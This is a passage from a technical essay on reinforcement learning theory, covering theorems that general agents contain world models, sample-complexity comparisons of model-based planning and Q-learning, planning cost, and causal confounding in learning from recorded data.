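Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and switching on the dishwasher in the next step, or a set of such sequences, any one of which the agent can complete. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

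The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability P to within

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth n = 51 | Depth n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.071 |

The depth of an agent's goals matters more than how reliably it achieves them. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 must contain a more accurate model than one that achieves nine tenths on goals of depth 51.

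For rare transitions, the permitted error can exceed the probability itself. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the permitted error is 0.021, about twice P, so an agent with this δ and n may not even have learned that the transition can happen.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two alternatives that it cannot pursue together. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds with an unknown probability P. Its goal is either to press a red button and then succeed in at most k of the next 25 attempts, or to press a blue button and then succeed in more than k of them. The goal's depth is 51, because each attempt adds two sub-goals (making the attempt and getting the required result) and the button adds one. The robot's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

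Blue is almost certain to succeed when k is 0, and red is almost certain to succeed when k is 25. An optimal robot switches from blue to red when k reaches the median number of successes, which is 18 if P is 0.7. The outsider subtracts a half to correct for rounding and estimates P as 17.5/25 = 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.1 could switch at k = 17 instead, where red and blue have success probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. The estimate would then be 0.66, an error of 0.04. The theorem's formula permits an error of 0.097 in this case, so it is quite conservative.

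The outsider repeats this procedure for every transition. For this, the agent needs to be competent only at a particular family of either-or goals, although Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents competent at all goals of depth n.

#### Agents that look one step ahead

Agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal *myopic* agent, one whose goals must all come true immediately after its first action, puts no bounds on the transition probabilities. To reach the chest in one step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get there. Left might succeed with probability 0.9 and Right with 0.8, or Left with 0.2 and Right with 0.1, and the agent would go left either way. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An agent with goals that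 take several steps has to compare sequences of events, and a ranking of actions is not enough for that.

#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of different depths. With queries of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and 0.066 for those with the most. At depth 50, the errors were 0.157 and 0.034. Queries deeper than 50 barely reduced the error further, and the lowest average error was 0.031.

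All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from them were accurate anyway. The average error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts for the worst case. So, at least in a small environment, it can be possible to recover an accurate model from an agent that fails completely on some goals.

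But the agents were model-based, meaning that each learned a transition model from experience and planned with it. The experiment confirms that the recovery program can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether model-free training produces a model, which would require model-free agents.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent doesn't randomise. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds for an agent that randomises, and so never fully commits to either alternative, if its failure rate is below one half. The outsider now looks for the value of k at which red becomes more probable than blue as the first action. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, the error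 is guaranteed to be at most 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that doesn't randomise. With 500 attempts, the limits are 0.032 and 0.024. The failure rate must be below one half because an agent that tosses a coin over every either-or goal achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, so the result doesn't depend on agents being able to handle very complicated instructions. The robot's goal with 25 attempts has more than 33 million entries when written out as a list of permitted sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with only two entries, such as succeeding r times in a row or failing s times in a row. If an agent prefers the successes, this shows that P^r is at least as large as (1 − P)^s, and enough such comparisons pin down P. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster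 than in the original theorem. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment, but with weaker guarantees.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to hidden states, proving that it holds even if the agent cannot see the state, and even if every state looks the same to it. The agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by moving at random, since random movement eventually reaches every state. Its only real decision is the first one, between red and blue, and it needs P to make it. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

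This works because the goals refer to the true states. If they referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing the underlying dynamics at all. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could recover in less extreme cases. The theorem concerns what an agent would need to be good at goals about the true states, not whether it could learn P in such a world.

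### Why new mechanisms demand more than new goals

An agent needs a causal model to be robust to interventions, but only a transition model to be competent at many goals. A transition table need not represent which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, as with the shop's queue and the gap on its shelf. Richens and colleagues point out that almost every table is compatible with causation in either direction. If the state on each day consists of the room's temperature and the machine's condition, the same table can describe both workshops. An agent that is optimal for every goal expressed in those states can therefore behave identically in both, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether cold causes jams or running machines warm the room.

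Richens and Everitt conclude that, in the opposite direction, optimal policies for all domain shifts do determine the optimal policies for all task shifts. An agent that handles every local intervention for one utility must contain the causal model and, by the converse theorem, that model is sufficient for other utilities over the same variables. Richens and colleagues therefore describe domain generalisation as requiring strictly more knowledge than task generalisation.

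"Strictly more" holds only for the variables that both kinds of agent deal with. The 2024 theorem recovers nothing about variables that don't affect the utility. An agent that forecasts jams robustly may know nothing about the car park, but an agent that can pursue any goal on the site has to know how the car park works.

A task-general agent also has some causal knowledge. Its transition table describes what its own actions do, which is interventional knowledge, and includes influences that take a time step or more. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to generalise across tasks.

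### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator is meant to keep a system's outcome as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, they proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, and they interpreted this fixed response as a model.

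That is a weak sense of "model", because a deterministic response can be the same in every state. A brick that holds a door shut regulates the door perfectly, but nobody could learn anything about the door's hinges from the brick. Richens and colleagues do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model, nor do Richens and Everitt.

The newer theorems avoid the problem by requiring the agent to change its behaviour correctly when the goal or the environment changes. The agent's response to each new goal or intervention reveals another fact about the environment, and with enough of these facts only one model fits. Conant and Ashby's regulator has one goal in one system, so we can infer little from what it does. The same is true of the brick and of a Q-learner with a single goal. An observer who sees the Q-learner go left in the hall learns almost nothing about where the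 doors lead.

*Representation theorems* in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs, which may be entirely false. By contrast, Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual dynamics, because they assume that the agent succeeds, which an observer can measure, and do not assume that it is rational.

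### Is there a "model-free path"?

In a passage headed "No model-free path to general agents", Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free approaches. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations.

The proof doesn't support the slogan as a statement about training methods, because the theorem applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it acquired its competence. If a Q-learner trained on thousands of goals became good enough at the either-or choices, one could recover the transition probabilities from its policy even though it had never estimated them. The theorem rules out general agents that lack this information, but it allows agents to acquire it through model-free learning. Richens and colleagues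 accept this when they write of "implicit" world models in agents trained without explicit ones.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model either. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts Richens and Everitt's definition of an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and has to assume separately that agents make optimal use of their world models.

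Suppose an enormous lookup table lists the right action for every goal and every history. An outsider could recover the transition probabilities from it, so it contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although no part of it represents the dynamics and it never plans. Even if "contains a world model" may be a misleading description of such a table, the theorem still limits what an agent can learn, because nobody could fill in the table correctly without enough information to work out the dynamics. Where the dynamics are too complex or too poorly observed to learn, no training method can guarantee competence at long goals, and the agent will have to keep learning as it acts.

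A more serious objection concerns the goals. Choosing between "at most 17 successes" and "more than 17" is close to answering a question about a probability, so good answers can be expected to reveal that probability. Cifuentes similarly observes that the goals in the partially observable case are independent of the rest of the world, and that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic of which alternative is likelier. Richens and colleagues could reply that ordinary tasks involve such comparisons. In their example, a maintenance robot can either attempt a difficult repair or look for an engineer, and it must compare the chances of success to choose well. But one such choice reveals only which option is likelier to succeed. Precise probabilities require many finely graded choices, and an agent could be useful in a factory for years without facing them.

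Another difficulty is that the goals in the proofs have no deadline, so an agent loses nothing by wandering for a thousand steps between attempts. But most reinforcement learning agents discount future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a success 50 steps away is worth about 0.5% as much as an immediate one, which gives the agent little reason to become good at goals of depth 51. Cifuentes suggests that adding a time penalty might make the partially observable version of the theorem false.

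The 2024 theorem is comparably strict, requiring low regret under local interventions on every environment variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't specify which part. They also caution that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn one, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

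An agent that has only one goal, or looks only one step ahead, can be optimal without a world model. As its goals become more varied and take more steps to achieve, it has to encode more of the environment's dynamics. To be robust when the environment's mechanisms change, it also has to encode causal structure.

Richens and colleagues also take their result as a reason to build explicitly model-based agents, since these can learn the model directly, use it to plan, and be inspected more easily. That recommendation needs further premises. If both approaches must end up with the same information, the choice between them depends on which one acquires it with less data, memory and computation, and the theorems don't cover that.

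## How much data, memory and computation each approach needs in theory

Theorists measure how much data an agent needs by its *sample complexity*, the number of interactions it needs to reach a stated accuracy with high probability. The cleanest comparisons concern problems small enough to fit in a table, with |S| states and |A| actions. The learner can use a simulator to sample a next state for any state and action, so it doesn't have to explore. It must estimate every action value to within ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

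### Problems that fit in a table

For any method, there is an environment that requires about

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Counting transitions and then planning achieves this optimum. Plain Q-learning needs about

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

as Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* The extra factor, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the largest possible value), the formulas give 10 billion samples for the planner and 1 trillion for Q-learning.

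The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning update. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5, even though each estimate averages 10. The agent then passes this overestimate back to earlier states. A planner also takes a maximum over estimates, but it averages all its samples first, so those estimates are less noisy.

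Li and colleagues' hard case for Q-learning has only four states. In one of them, the agent chooses between two identical actions. Either one earns 1 and usually leaves the agent where it is, but occasionally sends it to a state with no further reward. With γ = 0.99, the chance of leaving is about 0.003 and the state with two actions is worth 75. Because the next state is usually the same state, an error in its estimated value carries over into later updates. If every update's target were 0.01 too high, the estimate would settle 0.75 too high. A lower learning rate reduces the noise and therefore the overestimate, but it also slows learning. Li and colleagues prove that no constant rate avoids the extra factor, and neither does the standard schedule for lowering the rate over time. When each state has only one action, the same kind of update involves no maximum and reaches the optimal exponent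 of 3.

Without a simulator, an agent has to wait until it happens to visit each combination of state and action. Li and colleagues show that the |S||A| in Q-learning's formula then becomes 1/μ, where μ is the share of its time that the agent spends on the rarest combination. The shop has four combinations, but if the rarest is ordering stock for an empty shop, and the program does this on only one day in a thousand, the 4 in the formula becomes 1,000. The formula also has a term for how long it takes before the agent's starting point stops affecting which combinations it visits.

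### Closing the gap without a model

A variant of Q-learning removes nearly all of the penalty. The algorithm in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) works in rounds. At the start of each round, the agent freezes a copy of its Q-table and uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average update target for that copy. During the round, it moves its working table towards

target from the working table − target from the frozen table + batch average for the frozen table

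where both targets use the same new sample. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, with no reward and no discounting. The frozen table values A at 10 and B at 0, so the batch average is 5. The working table now values them at 10.2 and 0.1. An ordinary Q-learning target would be either 10.2 or 0.1, depending on where the agent landed. The new target is either 10.2 − 10 + 5 = 5.2 or 0.1 − 0 + 5 = 5.1, and both are close to the correct answer of 5.15.

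This method matches the optimum up to a logarithmic factor while storing a few tables of size |S||A| and no transition probabilities, so the penalty is not inherent in learning without a model. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (2024) improves the bound by another logarithmic factor. A survey, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), also notes that variance reduction can close the gap.

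However, the 2019 guarantee only covers ε up to 1. With γ = 0.99, action values can be as high as 100, so an error of 5 could be acceptable when data is scarce, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) proves that planning with counted transitions remains optimal for errors up to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

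This is surprising because a model learned from so little data can be very poor. Suppose there are a million states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10. The formula gives 10,000 samples for each action in each state, so the agent sees at most 1% of the states as outcomes of that action. If every state is a possible outcome, the model wrongly gives at least 99% of them a probability of zero. But planning only requires the average value of the next state, and 10,000 samples are enough to estimate that, as a poll of a few thousand people can predict the result of a national election.

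*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results up to November 2026. Model-based methods make optimal use of data whether the agent has a simulator, explores for itself, or has only a fixed set of old records, even when data are very scarce. It is not yet known whether a model-free method can do the same while keeping its memory advantage.

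That advantage can be large. A Q-table has |S||A| entries, while a full transition table has |S|²|A|. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 entries against 10 million. The difference is smaller if most transitions are impossible. If each action can lead to at most five next states from any given state, the model needs at most 50,000 probabilities. Chen and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that uses much less memory than a full model would, however many samples it collects. By this definition, a Q-learner that keeps all its experience for replay may not be model-free.

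These formulas apply to learning for one goal. If a planner reuses its model for k goals chosen in advance, the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of k. A Q-learner that has thrown away its samples must collect new ones for each new goal.

### Linear control

In many engineering problems the state is continuous, such as the position and speed of a drone. The standard test case is the *linear quadratic regulator*. Its state x is a list of n numbers, and the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where u is the control input and A and B are unknown matrices. The cost of each step is a quadratic function of x and u.

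*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) first studies how to evaluate a fixed controller. In a system with n state variables, an n × n matrix P determines how the controller's long-run cost depends on the starting state. The model-based method estimates how the state moves from one step to the next, then calculates P. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, fits P directly to the observed costs. In one family of systems, after a large number of steps T, the expected squared error is at most of order n²/T for the model-based method and at least of order n³/T for the model-free one. The ratio of the model-free error to the model-based error therefore grows at least in proportion to n. No method can improve on n²/T in this family by more than a constant factor.

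Counting equations gives some intuition for this. At each step, the learner observes all n coordinates of the next state, which gives n equations for the n² unknowns in the dynamics. It observes only one cost, which gives one equation for the n(n + 1)/2 unknowns in P. With 10 state variables, the model-based method gets 10 equations per step for 100 unknowns, while the model-free method gets one equation per step for 55 unknowns.

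Tu and Recht also compared a model-based way of finding a good controller with policy gradient, a model-free method that repeatedly adjusts the controller in the direction that appears to improve its performance. They chose simple systems in which the best controller cancels out the current state. Policy gradient needed more data than the model-based method by several factors of the state and input dimensions, even with common techniques for reducing its noise.

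These results assume that the true dynamics are linear. If they aren't, a linear model will have errors that more data can't remove. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but eventually perform better, because errors in a model don't limit them. Their theorems support the claim about data but cannot test the claim about eventual performance, because the model-based method they analyse already assumes the correct linear form.

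### What value functions leave out

Young and colleagues proved that fitting a model can narrow down the possible action values further than the Bellman equation alone, and a simple example shows why. A practice room has a green button and a red one. One opens the east door and the other opens the west door, and both doors lead to empty rooms where the round ends. A vault has the same buttons and wiring, but its east door leads to a reward of 10 and its west door leads to nothing. The agent knows everything except which button opens which door. It presses green in the practice room, and the east door opens.

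An agent that fits a model now knows that green is worth 10 in the vault. A Q-learner learns only that green is worth 0 in the practice room, which would also have been true if the west door had opened. The two empty rooms have the same value, and the Q-learner's update depends on the next room only through its value. The Bellman equation for this step therefore holds with either wiring, and the Q-learner still can't tell which button to press in the vault.

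Young and colleagues assume that both learners start with the same set of possible environments, which includes the true one. Their theorem doesn't cover a designer who knows more about the values than about the rules. If the designer already knows the true values, learning a model can only make things worse.

#### An exponential gap

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, prove that ignoring such differences can greatly increase the amount of data an algorithm needs. They define a model-free algorithm as one that starts with a set G of candidate value functions or policies, and whose only information about a state is the list of numbers that the members of G assign to each action there. In the vault example, G contains two value functions, one for each wiring. Both give the empty rooms a value of 0, so the algorithm cannot tell the rooms apart.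 The definition covers common forms of Q-learning and policy gradient. In the tabular case, where G contains every possible Q-function, the lists identify every state, so the definition imposes no restriction.

Now suppose the vault has 20 pairs of buttons, each with its own wiring and its own practice room. The vault opens only if the agent presses the right button in every pair, and after a failed attempt the agent can't tell which presses were right. A model-based agent can learn the wiring with 20 practice presses. An agent that is model-free in Sun and colleagues' sense learns nothing from the practice rooms, so it has to try combinations in the vault, and there are 2²⁰ (about a million).

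Sun and colleagues proved a theorem about a family of up to 2^H environments, in which a round lasts H steps and gives a total reward of at most 1. In each environment, a model-based algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of rounds that is polynomial in H. For any model-free algorithm that uses far fewer than 2^H rounds, there is at least one environment where it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy whose total reward is over 0.5 lower than the best policy's.

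The environments in the proof are factored and deterministic. The state has H variables with four possible values each, and the next value of each variable depends on the action and the current value of just one variable. With H = 20, there are about a trillion states, but a table of the rules for one action at one time step needs only 20 × 4 = 80 entries.

The result depends on what each algorithm starts with. The model-based algorithm is given the graph of which variables influence which, and learning that graph is a separate problem. Its set of candidate models must also include the true environment. This is a stronger requirement than having the true values in G, because the right model always gives the right values, but a wrong model sometimes does too.

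The bound can also fail to apply when G is richer. If G included a function that gave the two empty rooms different values, a model-free algorithm could tell them apart. Deep Q-networks can represent a wide variety of functions, so the theorem doesn't prove that they need exponentially many samples. But being able to tell the rooms apart isn't enough to make an agent efficient, because an ordinary Q-learning update in the practice room would still use only the value of the next room.

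### When the rules are simpler than the values

Agents usually need more data to learn a more complicated function, so which approach needs less data depends partly on whether the environment's rules or its optimal values are easier to represent. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example that works like a row of 100 lamps. Each action flips two lamps, and the agent earns a reward when they are all off. To predict what happens to a lamp, the agent only has to check whether the action flips it. But the agent can reach the reward only if the number of lit lamps is even, because flipping two lamps never turns an odd number into an even one. To calculate the value of a state, the agent therefore has to check all 100 lamps, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

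Zhu and colleagues measure complexity by the size of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a fixed limit on its depth. As the number of lamps grows, the circuit for the rules grows only polynomially, while the circuit for the values grows exponentially. They prove the same result for a broader class of environments. In experiments with simulated robots, they find that neural networks consistently have less error when approximating the transitions and rewards than when approximating the optimal action values.

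Counting lamps is only hard for shallow circuits, though, and a short program can do it easily by going along the row one lamp at a time. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the gap is significant and construct environments with a larger one. Some of these are based on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula. Checking a given assignment is easy, so the rules are simple. But representing the best policy or its values is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

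In another class of environments, the best policy is as simple as the rules, and only the values are hard to represent. Feng and Zhong suggest that the model may be easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the values. The lamp example fits this order because switching off any two lit lamps is always optimal. Agents that learn a policy directly can therefore avoid some of the difficulty of learning values, although they don't learn a model either.

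However, these results only show that such environments exist, and it is easy to construct others where predicting what happens is harder than calculating action values. Suppose a screen shows after each action whether the number of lit lamps is odd, and the agent now earns 1 at every step whatever it does. Predicting the screen is as hard as calculating the old values, but every action is now worth exactly 1/(1 − γ). Similarly, a robot with a camera may only need to stay on a path, while its model has to predict the movement of every leaf on a tree. A model like MuZero's can ignore the leaves because it predicts only rewards, values and likely moves.

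### How model errors grow with the horizon

A planner relies on its model for many steps at a time, so small errors can add up. The *simulation lemma* limits the total. Suppose the model has the right rewards, and its probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most e. Let V be the true value of a policy, V̂ its value according to the model, and D the largest difference between the two in any state. When we subtract the Bellman equation for V̂ from the one for V, the rewards cancel, leaving

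V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ over s′ of P̂(s′)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ · Σ over s′ of [P(s′) − P̂(s′)]V(s′)

where P and P̂ are the true and estimated probabilities of the next state. The sum with P̂ alone is an average of differences no larger than D. The other sum is at most e times the range of V, which is no more than 1/(1 − γ). So D ≤ γD + γe/(1 − γ), and therefore

D ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

The model's value estimate may be D too high for the policy the planner chooses and D too low for the best policy, so the chosen policy's true value can be up to 2D below the best policy's.

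For example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it takes along a ledge. After each step, it falls with probability e and then earns nothing more, but its model assumes it never falls. The model predicts a value of 1/(1 − γ), while the true value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

| γ | e | Predicted value | True value | Error | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
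| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |

In the last row, the model is 99% accurate at each step but predicts about twice the true value. Over 100 steps, the robot has a 37% chance of staying on the ledge.

Errors from random sampling are less harmful than the lemma suggests. Suppose γ = 0.99, so that about 100 steps matter, and the agent has N samples for each state and action. Its estimate of the average value of the next state will be off by about the spread of the possible values divided by √N. The total reward from a run lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 100². That is the total for all 100 steps, so the variance averages at most 100 per step, which is a spread of 10. The errors then add up to about 100 × 10/√N = 1,000/√N, whereas a spread of 100 at every step would give 10,000/√N. Reducing the total error to 1 therefore takes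 a million (100³) samples for each state and action instead of 100 million, which is why the optimal exponent is 3.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. They measure the model's error by its *χ² divergence*, which divides the squared error in each probability by the true probability and adds up the results. If the divergence is at most ρ for every state and action, the optimal action values change by at most √(ργ / (2(1 − γ)³)). For the robot in the last row of the table, this bound is 71 instead of 99.

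Errors in action values can also build up over a long horizon. If every entry in a Q-table may be wrong by up to 0.1, the action that looks best could be 0.2 worse than the best one. An agent with γ = 0.99 that made this mistake at every step could lose up to 20 in total discounted reward.

### The cost of planning

To make a decision, a Q-learner looks up the values of the |A| available actions and picks the largest. A planner has to calculate those values first. If it repeatedly updates every value using the Bellman equation, each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ. With γ = 0.99, getting the error from 100 down to 0.01 takes 917 passes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions per state and five possible outcomes per action, that requires about 46 million multiplications. The planner can then store the results and act as quickly as the Q-learner, until the goal or the dynamics change.

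Stopping the planner early can add a large loss, because Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee multiplies any remaining planning error by 9/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, even an error of 0.01 could add 9 to the loss. They calculate that the total running time of this kind of planning is proportional to |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The same formula gives the number of samples that plain Q-learning needs, and Q-learning does little work on each sample. At γ = 0.99, the planner therefore needs a hundredth as many interactions as Q-learning but does a similar amount of arithmetic. This is useful when interactions need to be kept to a minimum, as with a robot that wears out, but matters less when the environment is itself a fast simulator. Agarwal and colleagues also point to a faster planning algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of samples.

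When there are too many states to recalculate the value of every one, an agent can search ahead from its current state instead. If each state has four actions and each action has two possible outcomes, a ten-step search has 8¹⁰ sequences to consider, or about a billion. Agents such as MuZero examine only the most promising actions and use learned values to evaluate the states where the search stops, so they partly depend on the kind of knowledge a model-free agent learns.

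In factored environments, an agent could learn a small, perfectly accurate model from a modest amount of data and still be unable to work out what to do. Sun and colleagues note that planning in these environments is NP-hard, and that the best policy may be too complicated for any circuit of polynomial size to represent. Their exponential advantage for model-based learning is in the number of interactions with the environment and does not account for the computation that planning requires.

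## When causal structure can be learned, and what it buys

The theoretical comparisons of planning and Q-learning assume that the agent's samples show what happens when it acts. Records of other people's decisions may not show this, and the shop manager's books did not. Collecting more such records or learning a model from them does not fix the problem.

### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, but they don't write down the severity. The recovery rates are:

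| | Severe | Mild | Average in the records | Average if all patients got this option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Untreated | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Treatment helps both groups. But treated patients average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54, because nine in ten of them are severe cases, while untreated patients, who are nine-tenths mild cases, average 0.75. If the hospital treated everybody, half of the treated patients would be severe cases and the average would be 0.70.

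Suppose two agents learn from these records, with a reward of 1 for each recovery. A Q-learner that replays the records learns values of 0.54 for treating and 0.75 for not treating. A planner that counts transitions estimates the same two probabilities. Both agents therefore withhold treatment from everybody, and 55% of patients recover. That is fewer than the 64.5% who recovered under the doctors in the records, who could see how ill each patient was.

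Either agent would find the right numbers by acting for itself. If it assigns each patient to a group by coin toss, half of each group will be severe cases, and the averages will approach 0.70 and 0.55.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, trace the error to how a learned model averages over the hidden variable. For each action, the model weights the variable's values by how often they occurred when the expert chose that action. Among treated patients, 90% are severe cases and 10% are mild, but an agent that treats everybody will meet equal numbers of each.

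Confounding can arise when recorded data come from an artificial agent, not only when they come from a human expert. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The recorded data came from an agent with access to all 11 state variables, but the learner could not sense the angle of the thigh joint. A standard agent that practised without that angle performed less than half as well as one that had it, and adding good recorded data did not help.

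### Correcting the records

If the doctors had written down the severity, the same records would be enough. An analyst could calculate the recovery rate separately for severe and mild cases, then average the two using their shares of all patients:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) · P(z)

This is *back-door adjustment*, and for treatment it gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. An agent can get the same benefit by including severity in its state. The Q-learner and the planner would then learn that treatment is better for both severe and mild cases.

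*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for z. It must contain no effects of the action, and it must block every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. Severity satisfies both. Fever on the day after treatment violates the first if the treatment works by lowering fever, and comparing patients with equal fever would then hide the benefit.

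When making a series of decisions, the agent can adjust for everything recorded before each action, not just the current state. It still needs the two conditions that make a learned transition causal, namely no unmeasured confounder and records of each action in each kind of case.

A clinic described by Bareinboim and colleagues fails the second condition. Its doctors give one drug to the oldest fifth of patients, who don't recover on either drug, and a second drug to everyone else. If the first drug would cure 40% of all patients and the second 30%, the records would show recovery rates of 0% for the first and 37.5% for the second. Recording patients' ages would not fix this, because no younger patient received the first drug.

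When the confounder is missing from the records, other variables can sometimes be used instead. *Front-door adjustment* uses a variable through which the action has its whole effect, such as the level of a drug in the blood, provided the confounder does not influence that level directly. An *instrument*, such as a random delivery delay that leaves the hospital without the drug for a week, influences the action but has no other connection to the outcome.

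A *proxy* is a noisy sign of the confounder. Suppose a nurse flags 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, whether or not they receive treatment. Adjusting for the flag as though it were severity gives estimated recovery rates of 0.57 with treatment and 0.72 without, which is still the wrong order. An analyst who knows the nurse's error rates can correct for them. The nurse flagged 74% of the treated patients, which implies that 90% of the treated patients were severe cases, and similar equations give all four recovery rates. If the error rates are unknown, a second proxy with independent errors can supply the missing equations. But if the nurse flags severe and mild cases equally often, the equations have no unique solution.

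Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies from the recorded trajectories to correct a model's rewards, but they do not correct its transition probabilities in the same way. Those probabilities remain averages over the situations in which the expert chose each action, so a planner that uses them could still misjudge which states its actions lead to.

### When the records only limit the answer

Even without the severity or a substitute for it, the records limit what the recovery rate could be under each policy. Half of the patients received treatment and 54% of those recovered, which is 27% of all patients. The records don't show how the other half would have fared with treatment. If none of them would have recovered, treating everybody gives a recovery rate of 27%, and if all of them would have, it gives 77%. By the same reasoning, treating nobody gives a rate between 37.5% and 87.5%.

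The true values, 0.70 and 0.55, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show which option is better. Ranges calculated this way always overlap, because the upper limit for one option counts everyone who received another option as a success.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a modified Bellman equation to extend the lower limit to series of decisions. The equation uses the recorded rewards and transitions where the expert took the action in question, and otherwise assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state.

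An agent that maximises this lower limit has a guaranteed minimum performance, but it may choose the wrong action. In the hospital it withholds treatment, because the lower limit is 0.375 without treatment and 0.27 with it. In the shop with the hidden operating error, it makes the manager's usual choice, because the lower limit is 0.9 for that choice and 0.82 for the opposite. The opposite choice is better, since the true optimal action values are 7.56 for the usual choice and 8.2 for the opposite.

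The limits are more useful to an agent that can also experiment. If it tries a new drug and 90% of patients recover, that rate is above the upper limits for both old options, so the agent can discard them without testing them.

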